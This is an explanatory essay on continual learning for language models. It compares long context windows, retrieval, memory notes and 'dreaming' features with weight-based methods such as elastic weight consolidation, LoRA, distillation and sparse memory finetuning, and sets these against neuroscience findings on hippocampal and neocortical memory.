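Software keeps every key and value in a memory store called the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for its customers, warns that the cache can take up more memory than all the model's weights.

A hypothetical model of realistic size has 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Each of its 80 layers stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token, also at 2 bytes each. Each token therefore adds 80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, about 0.33 megabytes, to the key-value cache, which becomes larger than the weights after about 430,000 tokens.

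Computation grows faster still, because attention compares each token with every earlier one. Reading *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the text quadruples the work. TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) gives this as Patel's reason for doubting that context windows could grow from 2 million tokens to 1 billion without a new kind of architecture. Reading 500 times as much text would take 250,000 times as many comparisons.

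A job may not need a billion tokens, however. If a worker takes in 30,000 tokens a day (about 22,000 words, or two and a half hours of speech), a window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days of work, which is enough time for a newcomer to become experienced. The table shows the same calculation for other window sizes, with the costs for the invented model.

| Window (tokens) | Days of work at 30,000 tokens a day | KV cache | Pairs of tokens to compare |
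|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 4 | 42 gigabytes | 8 billion |
| 1 million | 33 | 330 gigabytes | 0.5 trillion |
| 2 million | 67 | 660 gigabytes | 2 trillion |
| 15 million | 500 | 4.9 terabytes | 110 trillion |
| 133 million (100 million words) | 4,400 | 44 terabytes | 8,900 trillion |

The longest windows that Transformer mentioned early in 2026, at one to two million tokens, would hold one or two months of such days. The editor's six months, about 125 working days, would need just under 4 million. On these figures the goal looks close. (Amodei's lifetime of 100 million words would last only twelve years at this rate, so he must have been picturing a much quieter life.)

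But the result depends on the daily figure. A video editor watches footage as well as reading, and a coding agent can get through 30,000 tokens in minutes. Patel suggested that six months of learning might take 10 to 100 million tokens, or 80,000 to 800,000 per working day. The memory is also expensive. One user's 4.9-terabyte cache would fill about a third of the fast memory in an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked AI chips. Engineers can shrink the cache and move it to cheaper storage between sessions, so the invented model probably overstates the cost.

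Amodei called long context an engineering problem, not a research one. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023, but thought they had stayed in that range for the next two years. He added that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei said this may happen because a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. Training on long contexts would address this, but Patel noted that the same computing budget would then presumably cover fewer examples.

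### Retrieval

Retrieval keeps most of the text outside the context window and brings in only what the current question needs. Transformer credits researchers at Meta with introducing the method in 2020, and chatbots use it when they search the web. In a typical system, a program first splits the documents into passages of a few hundred tokens. A smaller network turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and the program stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the program converts it the same way, finds the passages whose lists match best and copies them into the prompt. The model then answers as if the user had pasted them in.

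The program often scores the match with the same sum of products that measures overlap between a network's inputs. If each text became just two numbers, a question about refunds might be (0.8, 0.6), a passage on returning goods (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on parking (0.6, −0.8). The passage on returns scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the one on parking scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the program fetches the passage on returns. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per passage.

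Like a lookup table, a retrieval index stores new items without overwriting old ones, but the language model can also apply a retrieved passage to a case that the passage doesn't mention. The weak point is the search, which works well when the answer is in one place but badly when a lesson, such as a client's dislike of jokes in the opening minute, is never stated and emerges only from a hundred sessions.

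### Summaries and notes

When a long session is about to fill the window, the software can have the model summarise it and continue in a fresh window that starts with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Agentic AI's *Claude Managed Agents* lists it among the built-in features of Anthropic's service for running agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. If the model condenses 900,000 tokens to 10,000, it discards about 99% of the text and has to predict which 1% will matter. Patel's lost improvement is what happens when that prediction is wrong. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an alternative in which the model decides as it works what to keep, delegate or discard, and so needs only about a tenth of the active context.

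A model with a memory tool can keep notes between sessions. It issues a command to save some text, and the software stores that text in a file outside the model. In a later session, the software loads the file, or the model requests it, and the notes enter the context window like any other text. Transformer compares this with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on himself.

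ChatGPT has had a simple form of memory since April 2024. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, it relied on strong cues, such as a user telling it to remember something, and the stored facts grew less relevant over time. Anthropic offered memory to developers on its agent service in April 2026. According to notes on a company talk in jc-aiwiki, one customer, Rakuten, made 90% fewer first-pass mistakes with it. The vendor chose to present this result, and the notes don't include how Rakuten counted mistakes.

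In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the blogger simplythought argues that long context, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job. If every finished task leaves a note of 1,000 tokens, a context window of a million tokens can hold notes from 1,000 tasks. The blogger also proposes training models to take better notes. A model would write notes on its work, and the developer would then score it on further tasks with those notes in the window. Some of these tasks would resemble the original and others wouldn't, so that the model learned when its notes apply. Longer notes would score lower, to keep them from outgrowing the window. The blogger acknowledges that this might produce notes too dense for people to read, and reports no experiment. The training would improve a model's general note-taking skill before release, but the lessons of any particular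 job would still exist only as text.

### Dreaming

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now sell a further step, which they call dreaming. Anthropic announced its version on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) labels dreaming a research preview and describes it as a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and curates the memories. AlgeriaTech adds that it runs between sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and successful methods, and writes plain-text notes and "playbooks" for later use. For example, an agent might mishandle the same file format in three separate sessions. The pattern isn't visible in any one session, but a review of all three can detect it and record a single warning.

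OpenAI used the name earlier. It lists a first version, Dreaming V0, which worked alongside ChatGPT's saved memories in 2025, and Dreaming V3 in 2026. OpenAI says the earlier version helped with outdated memories but wasn't good enough to be the whole memory system. With the new version, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT writes a prose profile of the user under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of keeping a list of separate facts. It revises the profile in the background, so that it stops recommending restaurants in a city the user has left. Users can read a summary of the profile and correct it.

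OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts into later chats, follows stated preferences (such as a vegetarian diet) and updates its memories as dates pass, so that next Saturday's party eventually becomes a past event. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's score for factual recall on OpenAI's test rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. Even though OpenAI was testing its own product, the newer system still failed about one time in six.

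McClelland and colleagues theorize that human sleep changes connections in the neocortex, whereas dreaming in these AI systems rewrites text files. Like every method described here, dreaming leaves the model's weights unchanged. These methods are nonetheless mainstream. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context.

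### Context as a hippocampus

On one reading, a language model with these additions already has two complementary learning systems. The weights are the slow store. The context window and the notes are the fast one, which takes in an item after one reading without overwriting what it already holds. Retrieval finds a whole passage from a partial cue, as the hippocampus does, and dreaming goes over recent sessions during idle time, as replay does. The model can even pass the test of the lion at the watering hole, because if it saved a note about the lion, it can avoid the place from then on, as long as the note is in the context window when it matters.

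A frozen model with notes has no way to move facts from the fast store, its notes, to the slow one, its weights, so the consolidation rate *C* in the equations of McClelland and colleagues is zero. Frozen weights don't fade either, so the cortical strength of a new fact, S_c, stays at its release-day level, which is zero for a private fact about one company. The chance of recall, S_h + (1 − S_h) · S_c, then reduces to S_h, the chance that the software puts the right note in front of the model and that the model uses it. If that chance is 0.9 today, and nobody deletes the file or buries it under others, it will still be 0.9 in ten years. The frightened rats forgot much faster, but a rat that loses its fast store after a few weeks still has a cortical trace of what it learned, whereas a model that loses its notes has no trace of the fact.

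External notes are a good answer to the theory for keeping facts, because files don't fade and cost almost nothing to store. But in the theory, consolidation also builds general structure, like the knowledge of birds in Rumelhart's network, which shapes later responses without any lookup. A note influences a language model only while it is in the context window, where it takes up space, and the model has to work out the note's implications again each time.

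Patel makes this objection in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and hands the notes to another beginner, who does the same for the next. He argues that no text would let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the line. He thinks many workplace skills are like this, and that models that can only leave each other files won't do whole jobs as well as people.

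Mowshowitz answered an earlier version of the example in 2025. He wrote that Patel's student reads one set of instructions, while a model can take in up to millions of tokens, look up far more, build its own tools and try again from the same starting point as often as anyone likes. He was confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, though he granted that the language model alone couldn't do it. His approach puts the skill in software, which works for skills that someone can turn into a program but helps less with an editor's sense of when an interview has become dull.

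Amodei's view of pretraining suggests a different reply, that a language model isn't a beginner. A clarinettist learning the saxophone from good written notes will get much further than someone who has never played an instrument, because the clarinettist already has most of the skill and the notes only have to supply the difference. If pretraining covers nearly everything a job requires, notes may be enough for the rest. Patel's case is strongest for skills that pretraining missed and that nobody has managed to put into words.

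## The case that large pretrained networks can keep training

Skills that can't be captured in notes would have to be stored in the weights, where new training could overwrite old learning. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks this risk is much smaller for large models than the classic experiments suggest. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), he points out that developers already train language models in stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, that each use very different data. If every stage erased what the model learned in the one before, the finished model would be good at the last stage's tasks and little else. The models work, so Lampinen concludes that forgetting across these stages can't be catastrophic.

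During pretraining, a rare pattern may turn up once and then not again for a long time, while the model trains on everything else. Lampinen and his colleagues have argued in a preprint that the main reason larger models learn more is that they retain such patterns until the next occurrence.

The argument from training stages applies only to the conditions developers create. They run a handful of stages, each on varied data, smooth the transitions between them and can discard a run that damages the model. A model that learned from use would go through very many narrow updates, in whatever order events happened. The training stages also cause some forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies of the problem, including *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models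 lose some of their abilities and that averaging model weights reduces this forgetting. Lampinen himself says that scale, pretraining and standard precautions have greatly reduced forgetting in large models but may not have eliminated it.

### Why size and pretraining help

A training step changes each weight according to the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss (the measure of error) rises as that weight increases. Let g_old be the gradient for an old task and g_new the gradient for a new one. A step of size η on the new task changes the loss on the old task by about

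−η · (g_old · g_new)

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching elements. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the old loss rises. If they are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the step does almost no harm.

A network with more weights has more room for perpendicular directions. Two random directions among 100 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.1 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). Among a million weights, the cosine is typically about 0.001. Real gradients aren't random, because tasks share features, so it takes experiments to find out whether the effect holds for them.

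Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained small networks on handwritten digits in five stages, rotating the images a further 22.5 degrees each time. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end. The average drop was 36.9 percentage points with 32 units per layer and 26.7 with 2,048. The wide network also learned each new rotation slightly better than the narrow one, so it didn't forget less simply because it learned less. On a harder test with photographs in twenty stages, making the network eight times wider cut the drop from 37.3 points to 29.4.

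In the wider networks, gradients from different tasks were closer to perpendicular and more of their elements were near zero, so each new task changed fewer weights. The weights also ended closer to their starting values. Adding layers didn't reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it. A network with eight layers of 128 units forgot more than one with two layers of 256, despite having a similar number of weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that gradients can grow as they pass back through many layers, causing large changes in the early ones.

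Even the widest network lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, with only five passes over each task's data. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same kind of experiment, but with each task trained to convergence, and forgetting no longer fell with width. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) found that width helps when training stops early, and it cites an analysis in which the gains shrink as networks grow. Width therefore seems to protect old learning mainly while the weights stay near their starting point.

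Pretraining also protects networks against forgetting. According to a summary by Mirzadeh and colleagues, a 2022 study of scale by Ramasesh and colleagues found that large pretrained models learn tasks in sequence significantly better than models trained from scratch. Because that study predates today's language models, it is better evidence that pretraining helps than of how much it helps. Lampinen adds that the benefit of pretraining grows with scale in both vision and language models. A network that already has suitable features needs to change less. This resembles the revised complementary learning systems theory, in which the neocortex can learn quickly when new facts fit old ones.

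### Standard remedies

Interleaved training is still the most dependable remedy for forgetting, but the company that fine-tunes a model may not have the original data, privacy rules may forbid keeping it, and the amount of old material to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, modelled it on the brain, where connections that matter for an old skill become harder to change. (Kumaran and Hassabis, who wrote the 2016 update of the two-systems theory with McClelland, were members of the team.) After training on task A, the program stores the value of every weight and estimates its importance to A. While training on task B it minimises

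L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value after task A. F_i is the weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on more important weights. To estimate F_i, the program measures how fast the log-probability of the answer changes with that weight, squares this rate, and averages the squares over examples of A. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples gave a stable enough estimate for image-recognition networks.

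In the two-weight network that forgot item A, the springs reduce the forgetting but also keep the network from fully learning B. Item A relies equally on both weights, so each has an importance of 1. If B's loss is half the squared error and λ = 1, training on B moves the first weight from 0.5 to 0.25 instead of 0. The network then gives 0.75 for A, which should be 1, and 0.25 for B, which should be 0. With λ = 9, the weight stops at 0.45, and the network gives 0.95 for A and 0.45 for B.

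No value of λ leads to (0, 1), the pair of weights that suits both items, because a separate penalty keeps the second weight at 0.5. The formula has one importance number per weight, so it can't account for a rise in one weight making up for a fall in the other. Interleaved training finds the pair because it trains on A's output and doesn't penalize changes to individual weights.

Large networks have many weights that hardly matter to the old task, so a penalty on changing the important ones leaves more room to learn a new task. But the method has to store two extra numbers for every weight. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that later work questioned whether it suits longer sequences.

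Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 correction is the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% as many. The correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs and change the output in 16 directions.

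The original model is unchanged, so removing the adapter restores it exactly. A developer can train one adapter per task without losing anything, but the software must then choose the right adapter for each request, which Guo and colleagues call a key challenge for methods of this type. An adapter that stays on for every request can still disturb old abilities, since its 131,072 numbers are enough to change the response to almost any input.

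Distillation trains a model to match another model's outputs. To reduce forgetting, the other model is a frozen copy of the model itself, made before the new training. At each position in a text, the frozen copy gives every possible next token a probability p, and the model being trained gives it a probability q. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over all tokens. If there are only two possible tokens, and the frozen copy gives them 0.7 and 0.3 while the model being trained gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is about 0.08. It is zero when the two models agree. Like interleaving, and unlike the springs, this penalty constrains the network's outputs and lets its weights move.

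### Larger models that forget more

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several families of models on successive sets of instructions and tested general abilities such as reasoning and reading comprehension. Forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the opposite of what we would expect if scale cured forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* lists a fall of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for this study and about 2% for another.

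Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models start with better scores and so have more to lose. Suppose a small model falls from 30 to 25 on some test and a large one from 60 to 50. The large model lost twice as many points, but both lost a sixth of their score, and the large model is still far better. This may explain part of the trend, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that scale alone makes sequential fine-tuning safe. Their results do support Lampinen on another point, since a model that had already trained on diverse instructions forgot less in later fine-tuning.

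### Writing facts into a few slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested a harsher sequence in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one fact at a time. Each training batch held only paraphrases of a single fact, much as a deployed model might have to learn from one message.

Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only the 32 slots that match best. Training all the slots that a new fact touched still caused forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore updated only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact, ranked by a score from document search. The score multiplies a slot's share of the lookups in the current batch by log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number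 of background batches of ordinary text and n is the number of those that used the slot.

With 1,000 background batches, a slot that gets 1% of the current lookups and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. A slot that gets 2% of the lookups but appears in 999 background batches scores about 0.00002, so the program updates the specialised slot and not the general one. Facts in different slots can't overwrite each other, for the same reason that sparse codes reduce interference in the hippocampus.

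To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues tested the models on other factual questions and scored how much each answer overlapped with the correct one. The score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights, by 71% with low-rank adapters and by 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method also learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The other methods used a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. When the team switched them to the sparse method's optimiser, those methods forgot less but also learned less.

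The first two figures show that catastrophic forgetting still occurs in language models under these conditions. The third shows that it isn't inevitable, at least for facts in a fairly small model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already works well for facts. They hope to extend the method to coding and reasoning, where it is hard to look up the right past experience, but they haven't tested that. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add such memory layers to existing pretrained models. It also reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

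### Models that rehearse from their own knowledge

For skills, the best results come from methods that use the model itself as a source of training data. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that each come with an expert's worked example. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the example. In this method, the model answers each task without being given the example. A second copy of the model, the teacher, has the example in its context window and assigns a probability to every token of that answer. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

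The teacher performs well because the model learns well from examples in its context. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of tasks unaided and all of them with the example in view. The teacher also stays close to the model's usual writing. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning, so matching the teacher requires a smaller change.

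The team used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The table shows its percentage accuracy on each new skill and its average percentage score on six older tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

| | Science: new skill | Science: older tests | Tool use: new skill | Tool use: older tests | Medicine: new skill | Medicine: older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
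| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on the older tests by 5 to 12 points. Self-distillation lowered them by at most one point and taught the new skill better. When the team used self-distillation to train a single model on the three skills in turn, the model kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill decayed as soon as training on the next began.

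The method also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about 2025 disasters, which happened after its pretraining. The model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, against 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On questions that depended on the facts without mentioning them, the scores were 98% and 80%. A frozen model with notes lacks this kind of transfer. The model first uses the new material in its context window, and training then changes the weights so that it can do the same things without the material in context.

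The method needs about two and a half times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, whose in-context learning was too weak to make it a useful teacher, but its advantage grew from four points at 7 billion weights to seven at 14 billion. This supports the view that scale helps, though for an unexpected reason, which is that larger models make better teachers. The method struggled to make deeper changes to a model's habits, such as turning one that answers directly into one that reasons step by step first. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that some forgetting remains.

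In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) froze a copy of the model before each new stage of training, had it generate text, and mixed that text into the new training data in place of stored data from earlier stages. A tiny model trained in turn on addition, digit reversal, sorting and a variant of addition lost each skill when it moved to the next, but it kept all of them when the generated examples were included.

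They tried the same on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Prompted with only the marker that opens a text, the frozen copy wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. A KL penalty on these passages almost entirely kept the model's general-knowledge scores from falling. The penalty worked just as well on text from another model's training data. But when they trained on that text as additional data instead, the model forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because the text was new to it.

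Replay didn't help when the network was full. Marek and colleagues trained networks with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A network that had seen 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. A network that had seen about 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing English, whatever the strength of the penalty. The researchers note that developers who want small, cheap models train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit may matter in practice.

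The researchers also found that a low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps, and that replay makes a high rate safe. Most of their models were tiny by current standards, and only the Verilog experiment used one with a billion weights.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the conflict over how much networks forget comes from the choice of test. After ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' model fell from 74.3% to 35.3% on a test of following instructions, but only from 71.7% to 64.6% on MMLU. It improved from 71.1% to 73.7% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

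A low score can also overstate how much a model has lost. Among the studies that *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* lists, Kotha and colleagues (2024) concluded that fine-tuning distorts the model's inference about which task it faces, without erasing the ability to do the task. Jiang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the decline to a reduced ability to follow instructions. Lampinen cites work in which the early layers of a network kept information about old tasks, and retraining the output layers restored the old performance. The early relearning experiments with small networks also suggested that low scores can overstate the loss. For someone using the model, a hidden ability is little better than a lost one, but it is much easier to restore.

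The form of the training data also matters, and can matter as much as the amount. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or adapters learned much better from varied document passages than from paraphrases of single facts, though they still forgot. Shenfeld and colleagues found that simply continuing to train on the disaster articles left the model able to answer only 9% of direct questions.

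Comparisons of how much small and large networks forget depend on what the researchers hold constant, so different results can both be true. Luo and colleagues compared ready-made models, and the larger ones were better to begin with. Marek and colleagues trained small and large networks to the same starting loss, which left the larger ones with spare capacity, and these forgot less.

The evidence on adapters is the most confusing. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that adapters learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that adapters forgot somewhat less, but in Marek and colleagues' test on mathematical text, adapters learned less and forgot more. A method that barely learns will usually forget little, so a fair comparison requires methods that have learned the same amount.

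On this evidence, premise 1 is true of plain training on a narrow stream of new material, even for models with billions of weights. It is not true of all networks with shared weights, because a model with spare capacity can learn new material and keep the old if its training also penalises changes in its old behaviour.

This also weakens premise 3, because the old examples that the penguin simulation needed don't have to come from a separate store of episodes. Marek and colleagues got theirs from the weights. Self-distillation typically went through its new examples twice for skills and four times for facts, so the new material still has to stay available for a while, but an ordinary file can hold it.

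### Loss of plasticity

A network that doesn't forget can still lose plasticity, meaning it becomes worse at learning new things. Dohare and colleagues described this problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues observe in *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) that researchers usually work on either forgetting or loss of plasticity, not both.

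One cause of a network's losing its ability to learn is that some of its units stop responding. A common type of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every example, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference, so backpropagation doesn't correct them and the unit stays silent. Replay doesn't help, because the unit outputs zero for the old examples too. Replay can even make it harder to learn new tasks, as in work cited by Marek and colleagues where including a large share of old data in the training mix prevented forgetting but had this effect.

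Developers of language models commonly shrink the weights steadily during training and use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer. Both help a network keep learning. A more direct method resets some weights to random starting values, or pulls them back towards such values. This restores the ability to learn, but it would gradually erase old skills unless something maintained them. It also conflicts with elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights in place.

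Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that in many species, the response of individual neurons to the same stimulus shifts over days and weeks while behaviour stays the same. They regard this drift as a by-product of learning, not its cause. Still, it suggests that a lasting skill doesn't require fixed connections, which fits better with distillation than with penalties that pull weights back toward their old values.

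It is less clear how much large language models lose the ability to adjust. Marek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues in which models with longer pretraining could be harder to fine-tune. In Marek and colleagues' own experiments, some heavily trained networks, under a strong penalty on changes to old behaviour, failed to learn Spanish to the required level within 100 passes over the data. That looks more like a shortage of capacity, which a larger network would fix, than a loss of the ability to adjust.

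The new experiments are too short to settle whether large pretrained networks can keep training. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in a row, and most of Marek and colleagues' tests involved a single new task. Marek and colleagues name loss of plasticity as a possible problem for longer sequences. A model that trained on its work at the end of every working day would go through about 250 updates in its first year.

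## Does the evidence from brains show that two memory systems are necessary?

The experiments with machines weaken premise 3, the claim that continual learning needs a separate fast store and consolidation into a slow one. The evidence from brains has also changed since 1995, and it now supports a narrower claim than the premise makes. This change matters because supporters of the premise can argue that evidence from the brain, the only system that certainly learns for a lifetime, outweighs a few short tests on networks.

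### New memories that settle in two days

The frightened rats in Kim and Fanselow's experiment needed weeks before they could remember the cage without a hippocampus. *Schemas and memory consolidation* (Tse, Langston and colleagues, 2007) found that two days can be enough if the animal already has a framework, or schema, for the new memory.

They trained rats in an arena 1.6 metres square with six sand-filled wells. Each well held food of one flavour, such as banana or bacon. A rat tasted one flavour in a start box and then had to find the well with more of it. The rats practised every flavour once per session, with a session every other day. They started from a different side each time, so learning a fixed route didn't help. Over about a month they learned where each flavour was. When the researchers left out the taste at the start, the rats' choices fell to chance, so they weren't finding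 the right well by smell alone.

The researchers then swapped two of the flavours for new ones in nearby wells and let the rats find each new flavour once. The next day the rats dug mostly in the right places. The day after that, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in ten rats and gave eight others a sham operation. After recovery, both groups remembered the new places equally well. The researchers also operated on other rats at different times, and tested whether rats without a hippocampus could learn anything further.

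| When the rats lost the hippocampus | What they could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before any training | Did not learn the six places in 13 sessions, though intact rats did |
| 3 hours after one trial with each new flavour | Remembered the old places but not the new ones |
| 48 hours after one trial with each new flavour | Remembered the old places and the new ones |
| Before meeting two further flavours | Could not learn those flavours from one trial, though intact rats did |

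To check that the schema mattered, and not just familiarity with the task, the researchers trained nine intact rats in two rooms over the same period. Every flavour kept its place in one room, while the places in the other changed every two sessions, so the rats became familiar with that room but had no stable layout to learn. The rats then had single trials with new flavours in both rooms. A day later, they remembered the new places only in the room with the stable layout.

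So the neocortex doesn't always learn slowly, and Tse and colleagues called for a reappraisal of the assumption that it does. But the rats took about a month to build the schema, about as long as earlier studies had suggested consolidation takes, so the slow learning still happened, but before the new event instead of after it. Rats without a hippocampus couldn't learn where a new flavour was at all, even in an arena they knew well. The experiment is evidence that consolidation doesn't have to be slow, but it also supports the need for a separate fast learner, at least in rats.

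It is less clear how widely the finding applies to people. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* lists human studies in which people remembered objects, faces, facts and film clips better when the material fitted something they already knew. Better memory doesn't show that transfer out of the hippocampus was faster, and researchers can't test that by operating on volunteers.

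### Why the penguin was a hard case

McClelland responded to the rat experiment in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory* (2013). He kept the design of the 1995 network and compared the penguin with new animals that were consistent with what the network had already learned.

He first trained the network on 32 facts about eight living things, going through the whole set 1,000 times. He then taught it two facts about one new animal, without repeating any of the old ones. The new animal was a cardinal (a bird that flies), a trout (a fish that swims) or the penguin. The network learned the cardinal and the trout quickly, and its other knowledge was hardly disturbed. Learning the penguin took many more presentations and considerably damaged its other knowledge. Mixing in the old facts slowed learning even for the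 cardinal and the trout, which did little damage anyway.

The speed comes from backpropagation, which makes larger corrections when new learning can use what the network already knows. Consider a chain of two weights, where the output is the input times both weights. The input is 1 and the output should also be 1. The correction to each weight is proportional to the error times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, if earlier learning has set the second weight to 1 and the first starts at 0, the output passes 0.5 after six steps. If the network has learned nothing relevant and both weights start at 0.01, the first correction is a hundred times smaller, and the output takes 48 steps to pass 0.5.

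One fact about the penguin pushes its internal pattern towards those of the birds and the other pushes it towards those of the fish, so the pattern ends up somewhere in between. The network can then get the answers right only by changing the later weights, which it uses for all the animals.

McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, made the idea of "fitting in" more exact. They describe a network's knowledge as a set of dimensions, such as animal or plant and bird or fish, and split each new item into a part that lies along those dimensions and a remainder. Suppose a network has learned that birds move and fly, represented as (1, 1, 0), where the third number stands for a red crest, a feature it has never encountered. A new bird with a crest is (1, 1, 1). The network can learn the known part, (1, 1, 0), quickly without rehearsing anything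 old. The remainder, (0, 0, 1), needs a new dimension, which on this theory the network has to learn gradually, mixed with old items. Most new experiences presumably contain some of each, so there is no single answer to whether the neocortex learns fast or slowly.

The rats' brains seem to behave similarly. In *Schema dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (2011), Tse's team measured the activity of genes linked to changes in neural connections. Rats that had learned two new flavours in the familiar arena showed more of this activity in parts of the neocortex than rats that had met six new flavours in an unfamiliar one, although the second group had more to learn. The team took this as a challenge to the division between a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning cortex. In McClelland's matching simulation, facts that fitted the network's knowledge changed the critical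 weights much more than facts that didn't, and he concluded that the rat results are fully consistent with his theory.

McClelland's defence is fair, since he added nothing to the network to get this result. But he acknowledges that the 1995 paper hadn't emphasised consistency with prior knowledge, so the theory was fitted to the finding afterwards. The analogy is also loose, because the network learns a family tree of living things while the rats learned a map, and McClelland says his simulations are unlikely to do full justice to real brains. This leaves a narrower theory, in which slow, interleaved learning is necessary only for the part of an experience that doesn't fit prior knowledge.

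### How much old material has to come back

Even for that part, the brain may not have to rehearse everything it knows. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen used four animals and four plants, with no features shared between the two groups. When a new item shares features only with the animals, training can mix in just the animals, and the network learns the item faster with less interleaving overall. They call this method similarity-weighted interleaved learning.

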